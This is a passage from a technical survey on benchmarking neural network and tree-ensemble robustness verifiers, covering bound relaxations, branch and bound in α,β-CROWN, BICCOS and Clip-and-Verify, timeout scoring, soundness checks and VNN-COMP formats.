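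1. **Bound the input of each neuron.** Here z₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the first neuron is always on and outputs exactly z₁. The second neuron is unstable, because z₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3.
2. **Enclose each unstable neuron between straight lines.** If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the points (z, ReLU(z)) lie inside the triangle

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

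   This is the triangle relaxation. For the second neuron, the upper line is 0.75(z₂ + 0.1).

3. **Substitute back to the features.** The network subtracts the second neuron's output, so the worst case uses the upper line:

$$f(x) \ge 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) = 1.25\,x_1 + 2.75\,x_2 - 2.075 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at the corner (0.6, 0.5), where it equals 0.05. This is above zero, so the property holds and the verifier doesn't need to split anything. In the first section, bounding the two neurons separately gave only −0.1. The linear bound is higher because it expresses both neurons in terms of the same features.

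The true minimum is 0.1, and the remaining gap of 0.05 comes from the triangle. At the corner (0.6, 0.5), the second neuron outputs 0.1, while the upper line allows 0.15.

The same calculation for other values of ε gives:

| ε | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Unstable neurons | Separate bounds | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
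| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.54 | −0.14 to 0.34 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.70 | −0.30 to 0.50 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.20 |

When no neurons are unstable, the network is a single linear function inside the ε-box, so the linear bound is exact. At ε = 0.12 the network is still robust, but the linear bound has fallen below zero and cannot prove robustness.

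### Splitting an unstable neuron

Branch and bound settles the case ε = 0.12 by splitting on the second neuron:

- If it is off, then f = 2z₁, which is at least 2 × 0.06 = 0.12.
- If it is on, then f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which is at least 0.58 + 1.44 − 2 = 0.02.

Both bounds are positive, so two subproblems are enough. Neither needs the triangle any more, because the neuron is linear in each case.

With k unstable neurons, repeated splitting produces at most 2ᵏ final cases. The order of the splits matters a great deal in practice. NeVer2, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, picks neurons in early layers or neurons with a large relaxation area. An older verifier, which König (2025) covers in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, computes quick bounds for each possible split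 and chooses the split with the tightest bounds.

A mixed-integer program can express the same search, with one 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). The program resembles the one for trees, and letting the variables take fractional values again gives a bound that is easier to compute. However, general-purpose solvers scale poorly to large networks. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), Zhou, Brix and colleagues ran the commercial solver CPLEX on image classifiers with between 5.4 million and over 30 million parameters. CPLEX did not finish the first relaxation within 200 seconds, so it never began the search.

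### How α,β-CROWN combines the two

α,β-CROWN replaces the general-purpose solver with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU). It won the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) collected in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it still uses integer programming for smaller networks. The two Greek letters stand for quantities that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

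When a neuron has a positive weight, the verifier bounds its output from below with a line αz, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the first neuron is unstable too. The lower bound on f is −0.50 with α = 0 and −0.45 with α = 1, but −0.31 with α = 0.3125. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving each slope in the direction that raises the bound.

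**β makes a split count in the bound.** In the case above where the second neuron is off, every relevant input satisfies x₁ ≤ x₂. The bound of 0.12 came from the corner (0.58, 0.48), which breaks this condition. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(x₁ − x₂) is zero or negative throughout the case, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

$$f(x) \ge 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

With β = 2 the right-hand side becomes 4x₁ − 2, which is at least 0.32. This is the exact minimum for the case.

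α,β-CROWN first computes a range for every neuron and a bound on the output. If the bound is too low to prove the property, it picks a batch of open subproblems, splits each one, bounds the new subproblems in parallel on the GPU and discards those it has proven. It repeats this until no subproblems are left or time runs out.

To save time, verifiers of this kind usually compute the ranges of the hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them in every subproblem. In an example from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. However, once the search has made several splits, the reused ranges are looser than they need to be.

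### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also cut the ε-box into smaller boxes. In the toy network at ε = 0.12, cutting the range of x₂ at 0.6 gives two boxes with linear bounds of 0.007 and 0.29. Both bounds are positive, so this also proves the property. The method works because a smaller box narrows the range of every neuron at once, which shrinks the triangles and makes some unstable neurons stable.

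Input splitting suits problems with few features. Halving the range of every feature gives 32 boxes for five features, but would give 2⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST's 784 pixels. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, another competition tool, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, Zhou and colleagues used input splitting for controllers and other models with few inputs, and neuron splitting for image classifiers.

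Verification can be slow even for a model with few features if the region is large. One task in those experiments was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The model has only six inputs, but the property covers a large range of each. α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. Two new methods succeeded, and the slower one needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems.

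### Fewer subproblems: BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify

Ordinary branch and bound discards a proven subproblem and learns nothing from it. BICCOS, the method in Zhou, Brix and colleagues' paper, turns each proven subproblem into a constraint for the rest of the search. Suppose that the verifier has proven the case in which neurons A and B are both off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With p = 1 for "on" and p = 0 for "off", this gives the constraint

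$$p_A + p_B \ge 1 .$$

Such a constraint, called a cutting plane, also rules out fractional values such as p_A = p_B = 0.4, so it can tighten the bounds of other subproblems.

The constraint is often useless within the same search tree. If the search split on A first, then A is on throughout the other half and the constraint already holds there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the constraint by dropping the neurons that contributed least to the proof and checking whether the bound is still high enough. If B being off is enough for the proof on its own, the constraint becomes p_B = 1, which fixes B as on everywhere else. BICCOS also explores several shallow search trees before the main search to collect more constraints.

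On a CIFAR-10 image classifier called CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 9,903. On another, CNN-A-Mix-4, the average rose from 1,566 to 10,060. Each average covers only the instances that the method solved, and BICCOS raised the verified robust accuracy of CNN-A-Mix-4 from 51% to 56%. The additional instances were probably harder, which would raise the average even if the search had not become less efficient.

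Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the splits to improve the bounds on hidden neurons without recomputing everything. Relaxed clipping, the version that takes less compute, shrinks the input box. In the toy network at ε = 0.12, turning the second neuron off requires x₁ ≤ x₂. Since x₁ is at least 0.58 and x₂ is at most 0.72, both must lie between 0.58 and 0.72. This smaller box raises the lower bound on f from 0.12 to 0.32.

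Complete clipping, the version that needs more computation, keeps the original box and computes the best bound for each selected neuron under the new constraint. In a two-neuron example by Zhou and colleagues, the input of the second neuron initially lies between −13 and 5. When a split sets the first neuron to off, complete clipping lowers the upper limit from 5 to −3, so the second neuron must be off too.

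The paper reports results for three benchmarks with input splitting. ACAS Xu contains the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, lsnc tests the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems. The times are totals over all verified instances.

| Benchmark | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc: subproblems | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million |
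| lsnc: time | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu: subproblems | 7.15 million | 3.12 million | 1.53 million |
| ACAS Xu: time | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys: subproblems | 4.44 million | 2.69 million | 2.14 million |
| nn4sys: time | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

A verifier can solve fewer subproblems and still take longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping needed 20% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long, because it did more work on each subproblem.

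The times without clipping also need caution, because they seem to come from VNN-COMP 2024 and therefore from different hardware. In a separate comparison by instance, the ACAS Xu baseline took about 1.03 seconds on each easier instance and 19.2 seconds on the hardest one it solved, which adds up to about 160 seconds rather than 281. On that basis, clipping saved little total time on ACAS Xu, although the verifier solved one more instance with it.

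The evidence is clearer for CNN-A-Adv, where verified robust accuracy was 45.5% with and without clipping. With clipping, the average number of subproblems fell from 12,621 to 1,037, and the average time fell from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. The BICCOS paper reports an average of 63,810 subproblems, rather than 12,621, for the same network and baseline method. Most of the difference is probably because one paper averages over all verified instances and the other only over those that needed branch and bound.

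### Width

Each additional neuron may be unstable, meaning that the starting bounds do not fix it as on or off. In the example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, between 800 and 1,600 neurons (13% to 26% of the total) were unstable.

If 20% of a network's neurons are unstable, widening it from 300 to 600 neurons at the same percentage raises the number of unstable neurons from 60 to 120, and the largest possible number of on/off patterns from 2⁶⁰ to 2¹²⁰. Each subproblem also takes longer to solve in a wider network, because each bounding pass processes more weights.

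### Depth

Extra layers add neurons and also loosen the bounds. The ranges in each layer depend on the relaxations in the layers before it, so errors accumulate.

Suppose the toy network's output feeds another neuron whose input is f(x) − 0.08. At ε = 0.1, the true minimum of f is 0.1, so the new neuron's input is always at least 0.02 and the neuron is always on. But the linear lower bound on f is only 0.05, which gives a lower bound of −0.03 on the neuron's input. The verifier therefore has to treat the neuron as unstable and enclose it in another triangle, and this error passes on to the next layer.

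The number of unstable neurons depends on both the network and the bounding method, and tighter bounds give a lower count.

The large benchmark collections cannot separate the effects of width and depth. König assembled 79 networks from earlier work on verification to be representative and diverse, but they differ in size, training and activation function. An experiment on width would have to keep the number of layers, the training method, the accuracy and ε fixed. An experiment on depth would have to do the same, but with width fixed instead of the number of layers.

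### Perturbation radius

The effect of ε is easier to isolate because ε can change while the network and the example stay the same. In the toy network, the second neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.05, and the first once it exceeds 0.15. Katz and colleagues also changed only ε in the runs from the first section, and the proof time for one example rose more than 2,000-fold.

The most difficult instances tend to be those where ε is close to the true limit of robustness. As ε grows past that limit, counterexamples eventually become easy to find. The toy network is robust up to ε = 0.125. Below 0.11, the linear bound proves robustness without a split, and above 0.125, a single counterexample disproves it. The verifier has to split only between these two values.

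The same ε can therefore produce very different sets of instances, even when verifiers solve a similar share of each. König tested three GPU-based verifiers on 2,500 instances with ReLU networks for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, all at ε = 0.012. At least one of the verifiers solved more than 90% of the instances in each set. The solved instances gave 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples on MNIST, and 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples on CIFAR-10.

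### Training

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different numbers of unstable neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) used this early on by training networks so that more of their neurons would stay always on or always off.

A large network can be easier to verify than a small one if fewer of its neurons are unstable. A network with 6,000 neurons, 20 of them unstable, has at most about a million on/off patterns, while a network with 300 neurons, 60 of them unstable, has up to about 10¹⁸.

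The BICCOS experiments come fairly close to a controlled comparison. They include four CIFAR-10 classifiers with the architecture CNN-A and different training. "Adv" stands for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, "Mix" for a mixed training method, and the suffix 4 for a second training setting. Zhou and colleagues verified all four at ε = 2/255 with the same baseline method and a limit of 200 seconds per instance:

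| Network | Verified robust accuracy | Upper limit from attacks | Time per verified example | Subproblems per hard instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 50.0% | 5.17 s | 63,810 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 49.5% | 0.78 s | 14,874 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 53.0% | 4.78 s | 24,966 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.80 s | 1,566 |

The average number of subproblems differs by a factor of about 40, although the architecture, ε and verifier are the same. The comparison is imperfect because the averages cover only the instances the verifier solved. CNN-A-Mix, for instance, needed fewer subproblems than CNN-A-Adv but left more examples undecided. The gap between its verified accuracy and the upper limit is 10.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for CNN-A-Adv. The table shows that the details of training matter, but not how much robust training helps overall, because it includes no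 network with standard training.

### ACAS Xu and the limits of parameter counts

The 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, or about 13,000 parameters. They are all the same size by any measure based on architecture, yet some instances take far longer to verify than others.

In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, α,β-CROWN without clipping averaged about one second and 12,615 subproblems on the easier instances. Instance 73 took 19.2 seconds and about 5.5 million subproblems, roughly three quarters of all subproblems on the benchmark. Without clipping, the verifier had not decided instance 65 by the time limit, but relaxed clipping solved it in 9.2 seconds and complete clipping in 6.9. The difficulty of an instance therefore also depends on the property and the algorithm.

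The number of parameters in a network predicts the time for one bounding pass better than it predicts the number of passes, as a comparison of ACAS Xu with much larger networks also shows. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers with millions of parameters, the baseline method needed on average only 1,536 and 831 subproblems per verified instance, respectively. These counts are only roughly comparable with those for ACAS Xu, because the searches split neurons instead of inputs and left many instances undecided. The larger networks still took longer, at more than 8 seconds per verified instance, because each subproblem takes more computation.

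An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. Fifty full trees of depth 6 have the same number of leaf combinations, but these counts don't determine which model is faster to verify.

The number of features limits how many of these combinations are possible. If the fifty trees use five features and their 3,150 thresholds are all different and spread evenly across them, the thresholds cut the input space into at most 631⁵ boxes, or about 10¹⁴. For a network of this shape with five features, the general limit on linear regions from the first section is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. With 784 features, the trees would have only about four thresholds per feature, but the limit on the number of boxes would be far above 2³⁰⁰, so it would not rule out any combinations.

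Checking an on/off pattern also takes more work than checking a combination of leaves, because it requires solving a linear problem rather than just computing a sum. Like the worst-case limits in the first section, the counts 10¹⁴ and 10⁵¹ do not predict running times, because verifiers skip most cases.

### Which sizes to report

The most informative measure of verification difficulty for either kind of model is the number of decisions whose outcome can change inside the ε-box. These decisions are split tests in tree ensembles and unstable neurons in networks. Both counts vary between examples, so a benchmark should record them for each instance.

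| What to report | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Trees, total leaves, maximum depth | Layers, neurons per layer, parameters |
| Input region | Number of features, ε | Number of features, ε |
| Open decisions | Thresholds inside the ε-box, reachable leaves per tree | Unstable neurons before the first split, and the method used to bound them |
| Training | Algorithm and any robust training | Algorithm and any training for robustness or stability |
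| Work done | Boxes or combinations visited | Subproblems visited, and whether the tool split inputs or neurons |

The counts in the last row help explain a running time, but they are not comparable between trees and networks. Averages should appear with the number of undecided instances, because a tool can lower its average by failing on the hardest cases.

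## Choosing instances, time limits, hardware and scores

A researcher who times a verifier makes several choices that can change the result as much as the verifier itself does. The following order works for tree ensembles and networks alike, and it keeps the results from influencing the choices:

1. Choose the test examples.
2. Choose ε and the question to ask at that ε.
3. Fix the time limit and the rule for scoring timeouts.
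4. Fix the hardware, the memory limit and the tools.
5. Run every tool on every instance.
6. Check the answers.
7. Report the results, including the undecided instances.

### Test examples

Researchers should draw the examples at random from the test set and record the list before running any verifier. If they choose examples after seeing run times, they can easily leave out the few slow ones that often account for most of the total time, as in the VoTE runs.

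Misclassified examples don't belong in the timing sample, because there is no correct prediction to protect. They still count as failures in verified robust accuracy, so the report should state how many there were.

Small samples give imprecise timeout rates. If 10 of 100 instances time out, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. If 100 of 1,000 time out, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

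The sample also needs instances of intermediate difficulty, because instances that every tool solves immediately, or that no tool solves, cannot be used to distinguish between tools. Relusplitter is a benchmark included in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its developers argue that many existing network instances are too easy or too hard in this way. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify. This helps compare network verifiers, but it would bias a comparison with trees, because nobody would deploy the rewritten network.

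### Choosing ε

One option is to fix the radii in advance, as König did with nine values between 0.004 and 0.04. Fixed radii are easy to reproduce, and they have a practical meaning if they come from the application, for example from a sensor's known error. But they depend on how the features are scaled, so both kinds of model need the same scaling.

A fixed radius may be far from the model's robustness limit. A loose bound or a simple attack is then enough to settle most instances, which makes every tool in the study look fast.

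The radius can also change which tool looks best. In König's experiments on MNIST, most other CPU-based tools clearly outperformed Marabou at small radii, but Marabou matched or beat them at large radii.

The alternative is to calibrate ε to a target attack success rate, as Gerlach and colleagues did in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* with their target of 10%. They define the rate as

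$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{verified robust accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{accuracy}} .$$

Their procedure trains an ordinary random forest, checks which test examples have a counterexample at the current ε, computes η, and uses the result to estimate a better ε. It repeats these steps until η is within two percentage points of the target. It also stores the smallest successful perturbation found for each example, so later rounds can skip many of the checks.

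The calibrated radii differed by a factor of about 400 between datasets, so no single fixed radius would have suited all six. However, they did not transfer reliably to other models. Gerlach and colleagues later tuned new random forests for accuracy and robustness and tested them at the same radii. The success rates below follow from the median accuracies they report:

| Dataset | Calibrated ε | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Success rate |
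|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0033 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 4% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 10% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 29% |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 87% |

A study that calibrates ε should therefore report the success rate for every model it times, not just the target, and calibrate on examples outside the timing sample.

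Calibrating the radius separately for a tree ensemble and a network would give the less robust model a smaller radius, so the two verifiers would be solving different problems. A better design centers a grid of radii on one calibrated value and tests both models at every radius.

### Deciding robustness or finding the smallest attack

Checking robustness at a fixed ε is a decision problem, and finding the smallest harmful perturbation is an optimisation problem. Their run times are not comparable, partly because the search for the smallest perturbation has to work close to the robustness limit.

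The toy network requires splitting only at radii between 0.11 and 0.125. A binary search between 0 and 0.3 tests 0.15, 0.075, 0.1125, 0.131, 0.122 and so on. The first two are easy, but from the third radius onwards every proof requires a split. A decision study with a fixed radius of 0.075 would include none of the hard cases.

The two tasks also call for different solver settings. Gerlach and colleagues only needed to know whether a counterexample existed at each radius, so they switched off some of SCIP's preparatory steps and set it to prioritize finding any valid solution.

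Time limits need care too. A search in the MNIST experiment by Devos and colleagues had ten steps of up to 10 seconds each, so its time budget was ten times that of a 10-second decision run.

### Time limits and timeouts

The time limit and the rule for scoring timeouts can decide which tool has the better average. Suppose two tools run on the same 100 instances:

- Tool A solves 90 instances in 1 second each and times out on the other 10.
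- Tool B solves all 100 in 30 seconds each.

On the instances it solves, A is 30 times faster. To include the timeouts, a study has to assign them a time. König counts each one at the limit. Another common rule, PAR2 (penalised average runtime), counts each one at twice the limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, A's PAR2 score is

$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 1{,}200}{100} = 120.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

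The results for two limits are:

| Measure | Tool A, 60 s limit | Tool A, 600 s limit | Tool B, either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over solved instances | 1 s | 1 s | 30 s |
| Average, timeouts counted at the limit | 6.9 s | 60.9 s | 30 s |
| Average, timeouts counted at twice the limit | 12.9 s | 120.9 s | 30 s |
| Timeout rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Under PAR2, A wins with the 60-second limit and B wins with the 600-second limit. The ranking switches at about 145 seconds, or at 291 seconds if each timeout is scored as the limit itself. A researcher who chose the limit or the scoring rule after the run could make either tool win.

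The time limit should be based on the intended use, for example the longest time a developer would wait for an answer. If the budget allows, a longer limit is more informative, because the recorded times also show which instances the tool would have solved under any shorter limit. This inference doesn't hold for tools that plan their search around the limit.

### Hardware and solvers

Some verifiers use a single CPU core and others a whole GPU, so "faster" can mean either less time to one answer or more answers per hour. Suppose a CPU tool needs 40 seconds per instance on one core, and a GPU tool needs 2 seconds. For a single answer, the GPU tool is 20 times faster. But on a machine with 32 cores, the CPU tool can run 32 instances at once and finish one every 1.25 seconds on average, so it completes 60% more instances per hour than the GPU tool. The gain would be smaller if parallel runs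 slow each other down. A study should state which of the two it measures.

A third option is to compare costs. König gave each CPU tool one core, 3 GB of memory and 3,600 seconds per instance. In a separate analysis, König estimated from cloud prices that the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, and cut the GPU tools' limit accordingly, to about 77 seconds. The GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient in many categories. However, across all nine radii, Marabou had the most MNIST instances that no other tool solved within the budget. König calls the comparison illustrative because it depends on many assumptions about prices and equivalent machines.

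Memory limits can also affect the result. The CPU tool nnenum often ran out of memory on MNIST. With 30 GB instead of 3 GB, it solved few additional instances and mostly ran out of time. Reporting only the out-of-memory failures would have wrongly suggested that more memory would fix the problem.

On very easy instances, starting the tool and loading the model can take longer than the verification. Timing each tool on a trivial model measures this overhead. The overhead matters particularly for small tree ensembles, which a specialised verifier can check in milliseconds.

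The choice between a general-purpose solver and a specialised one can matter more than the hardware, as the HIGGS results for merging and the integer program showed. Gerlach and colleagues ran all their tree models through SCIP, a general-purpose solver. This is a consistent way to compare training methods, but their times do not show how fast tree verification can be. Comparing them with α,β-CROWN's times on networks would mean comparing a general solver on one core with a specialised tool on a GPU.

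König used each tool's default settings, as most users would, while competition teams tune theirs to the benchmarks. Either approach is defensible if a study uses it for both tree and network verifiers.

### Running more than one tool

No single neural network verifier in König's study was best on all instances. The table shows how many of 2,500 instances with ReLU networks some of the tools solved on each dataset at ε = 0.012:

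| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| At least one of five CPU tools | CPU | 1,913 | 972 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of three GPU tools | GPU | 2,308 | 2,364 |

Testing only one tool can understate what CPU or GPU tools can do. On CIFAR-10, nnenum alone settled 3% of the instances, while the five CPU tools together settled 39%. α,β-CROWN alone settled over 500 fewer CIFAR-10 instances than the GPU tools did together.

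Some of these differences do not reflect better search methods, because many tools did not support a network's structure or stopped with an unexplained error. Such failures account for much of BaDNB's poor result on MNIST. A user gets no answer whether a tool times out or does not support the network, but lack of support does not show how hard the network is to verify. A study should therefore count timeouts, memory failures and other errors separately.

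König uses two measures to show how much each tool adds. The marginal contribution is the number of solved instances that would be lost without the tool. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST it is zero, because α,β-CROWN solved no instance that the other two GPU tools both failed to solve. The Shapley value avoids this odd result by averaging the tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. By this measure, α,β-CROWN contributes 966 instances, MN-BaB 903 and BaDNB 440.

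Combining tools can help even without extra computing time. Neurify alone solved 915 CIFAR-10 instances with a limit of 3,600 seconds per instance. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 with 1,800 seconds per tool on each instance. In the invented example, running tool A for 2 seconds and then switching to tool B solves all 100 instances in 4.1 seconds on average, which is far better than B alone.

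A claim that networks are slow to verify therefore needs several network verifiers behind it, and a claim about trees needs several tree verifiers.

### Checking the answers

To check a counterexample, the researcher runs the model on it and confirms that the class changes and no feature has moved by more than ε. Rounding can affect the result for inputs very close to the decision boundary. A claimed proof is harder to check, because most tools produce no evidence for another program to verify.

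If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. Comparing tools this way can't expose a wrong proof when no tool finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of a benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample, and these results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test networks that contain known counterexamples. They planted each one as follows:

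1. Pick a random example and a point near the edge of its ε-box.
2. Train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else.
3. Attack the finished network with far more effort than a verifier normally spends, and discard the instance if the attack succeeds.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any "proof" on one of these instances is false. The networks also come with ordinary instances, so developers can't assume that every property fails.

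α,β-CROWN and another tool, NeuralSAT, each claimed ten false proofs when splitting on neurons, all on networks with average-pooling layers. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a software library that both tools use, which wrongly assumed that two settings of a pooling layer were always equal. Two tools that agree are therefore not independent evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed 29 false proofs on other types of network, and the cause remains unknown. None of the tested tools made a false claim on the plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks.

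Passing such a test doesn't show that a tool is correct, since a tool that times out on every instance also passes. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, tests both kinds of answer. It translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, so the right verdict is known for each. Kantchelian and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT into trees could provide the same test for tree verifiers.

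For tree ensembles, the best-documented error occurs in models with more than two classes. The usual method compares two classes at a time, using the difference between their scores. This is exact for local robustness, because the property is violated if any other class outscores the predicted one. It can fail for targeted attacks, where the question is whether any allowed input receives a particular class.

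Suppose an attacker wants the model to predict class 0, and the model can produce only two sets of scores for classes 0, 1 and 2 within the ε-box: (15, 6, 18) and (16, 20, 8). Class 0 beats class 1 in the first set and class 2 in the second, so both pairwise checks succeed. But the model predicts class 2 for the first set and class 1 for the second, so it never predicts class 0.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) measured how often this happens in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*. On six standard datasets, pairwise checks failed to settle 7% to 30% of targeted instances for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. The paper calls these results incorrect in its abstract but inconclusive in its experiments. An attack did exist in some of these cases, but treating every inconclusive case as a successful attack would have been wrong for up to 16% of instances with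 boosted trees and 21% with forests.

The finding also affects earlier timings. The Veritas experiment on MNIST looked for inputs on which a chosen digit outscores the original one, but a third digit could still outscore both. On boosted trees, the pairwise method was also much faster than the correct one. On a dataset of letters, it took 0.02 seconds per instance, compared with 0.15 for the correct method.

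### Reporting the results

A solved-over-time curve shows the share of instances solved within each amount of time. In the invented example, A's curve jumps to 90% at 1 second and stays there, while B's stays at zero until 30 seconds and then jumps to 100%. Readers can see which tool suits their own time limit without a scoring rule. Curves from real tools also cross. On König's MNIST instances, MN-BaB solved more early on, but α,β-CROWN had solved more by the end.

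A curve also shows how widely run times vary, which an average alone does not. For targeted attacks on boosted trees for MNIST, Devos, Cascioli and Davis report an average of 0.84 seconds with a standard deviation of 6.95 seconds.

The timeout rate belongs next to every verified robust accuracy, because undecided instances can change the ranking of two models. Ladner and colleagues include results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, each with 10,000 test examples and a limit of 1,000 seconds:

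| Network | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Timeout rate | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column assumes that every undecided example is robust. CNN-7 has higher verified accuracy, but the wider network could still be more robust. Timeout rates across the six networks in this benchmark ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%.

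Benchmarks should count and time proofs and counterexamples separately. Many tools run a quick attack to find counterexamples before the main search, so a tool that is weak at proving robustness can still have a high combined total. On König's CIFAR-10 instances, BaDNB solved 504 more than α,β-CROWN. The GPU tools found only 102 proofs in total on these instances, so at least 402 of the 504 must come from counterexamples. BaDNB's lead is therefore weak evidence about which tool is better at proving robustness.

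For undecided instances, tools like Veritas can also report how close they came. For a task that asks for the highest output, Devos and colleagues use the relative bound gap,

$$\frac{\text{upper bound} - \text{lower bound}}{\text{upper bound}} .$$

If the highest output lies between 8 and 10, the gap is 20%. On randomly generated tasks, Veritas reached a gap of at most 50% in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 69% of cases on Higgs. Merging did so in 3% to 11% of cases.

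For a robustness decision, the sign of the bounds matters more than the size of the gap. Bounds of 0.1 and 2 on the lowest score prove robustness despite a gap of 95%, while bounds of −0.01 and 0.01 leave it undecided. A study of local robustness should therefore report both bounds for each undecided instance.

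## What VNN-COMP standardises and what tree verification lacks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on the same networks and properties, on machines of equal cost, and score the answers under published rules. Tree verification appears to have no comparable event, so researchers who benchmark tree verifiers choose their own models, time limits and hardware.

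### ONNX models and VNN-LIB properties

For each instance, a tool receives a time limit and two files. One contains the network in ONNX, an open format that stores a trained model as a graph of operations. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a language that describes what a counterexample would look like. For the toy network at ε = 0.1 around (0.7, 0.6), the main lines in VNN-LIB 1.0 would be:

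```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_1 0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.7))
(assert (<= Y_0 0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the two features and Y_0 is the output. Here, "unsat" means that the network is robust. With more than two classes, the last line becomes a list of alternatives, one for each other class the network could predict.

The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0 led benchmark developers to change the networks themselves. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. The format could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the developers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer. In a benchmark on power grids, the developers built sines and cosines into the network because the format could not express them.

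Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar and allows properties that involve several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came with a 2.0 version.

### Who chooses the instances and time limits

In VNN-COMP, a benchmark is a set of related instances. According to the VNN-COMP website, people who propose one provide the networks, the properties and a way to generate instances from a random seed. Teams can tune their tools to a benchmark, but they must fix the settings before the organisers publish the final instances. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadline for tools more than seven weeks after the deadline for new benchmarks.

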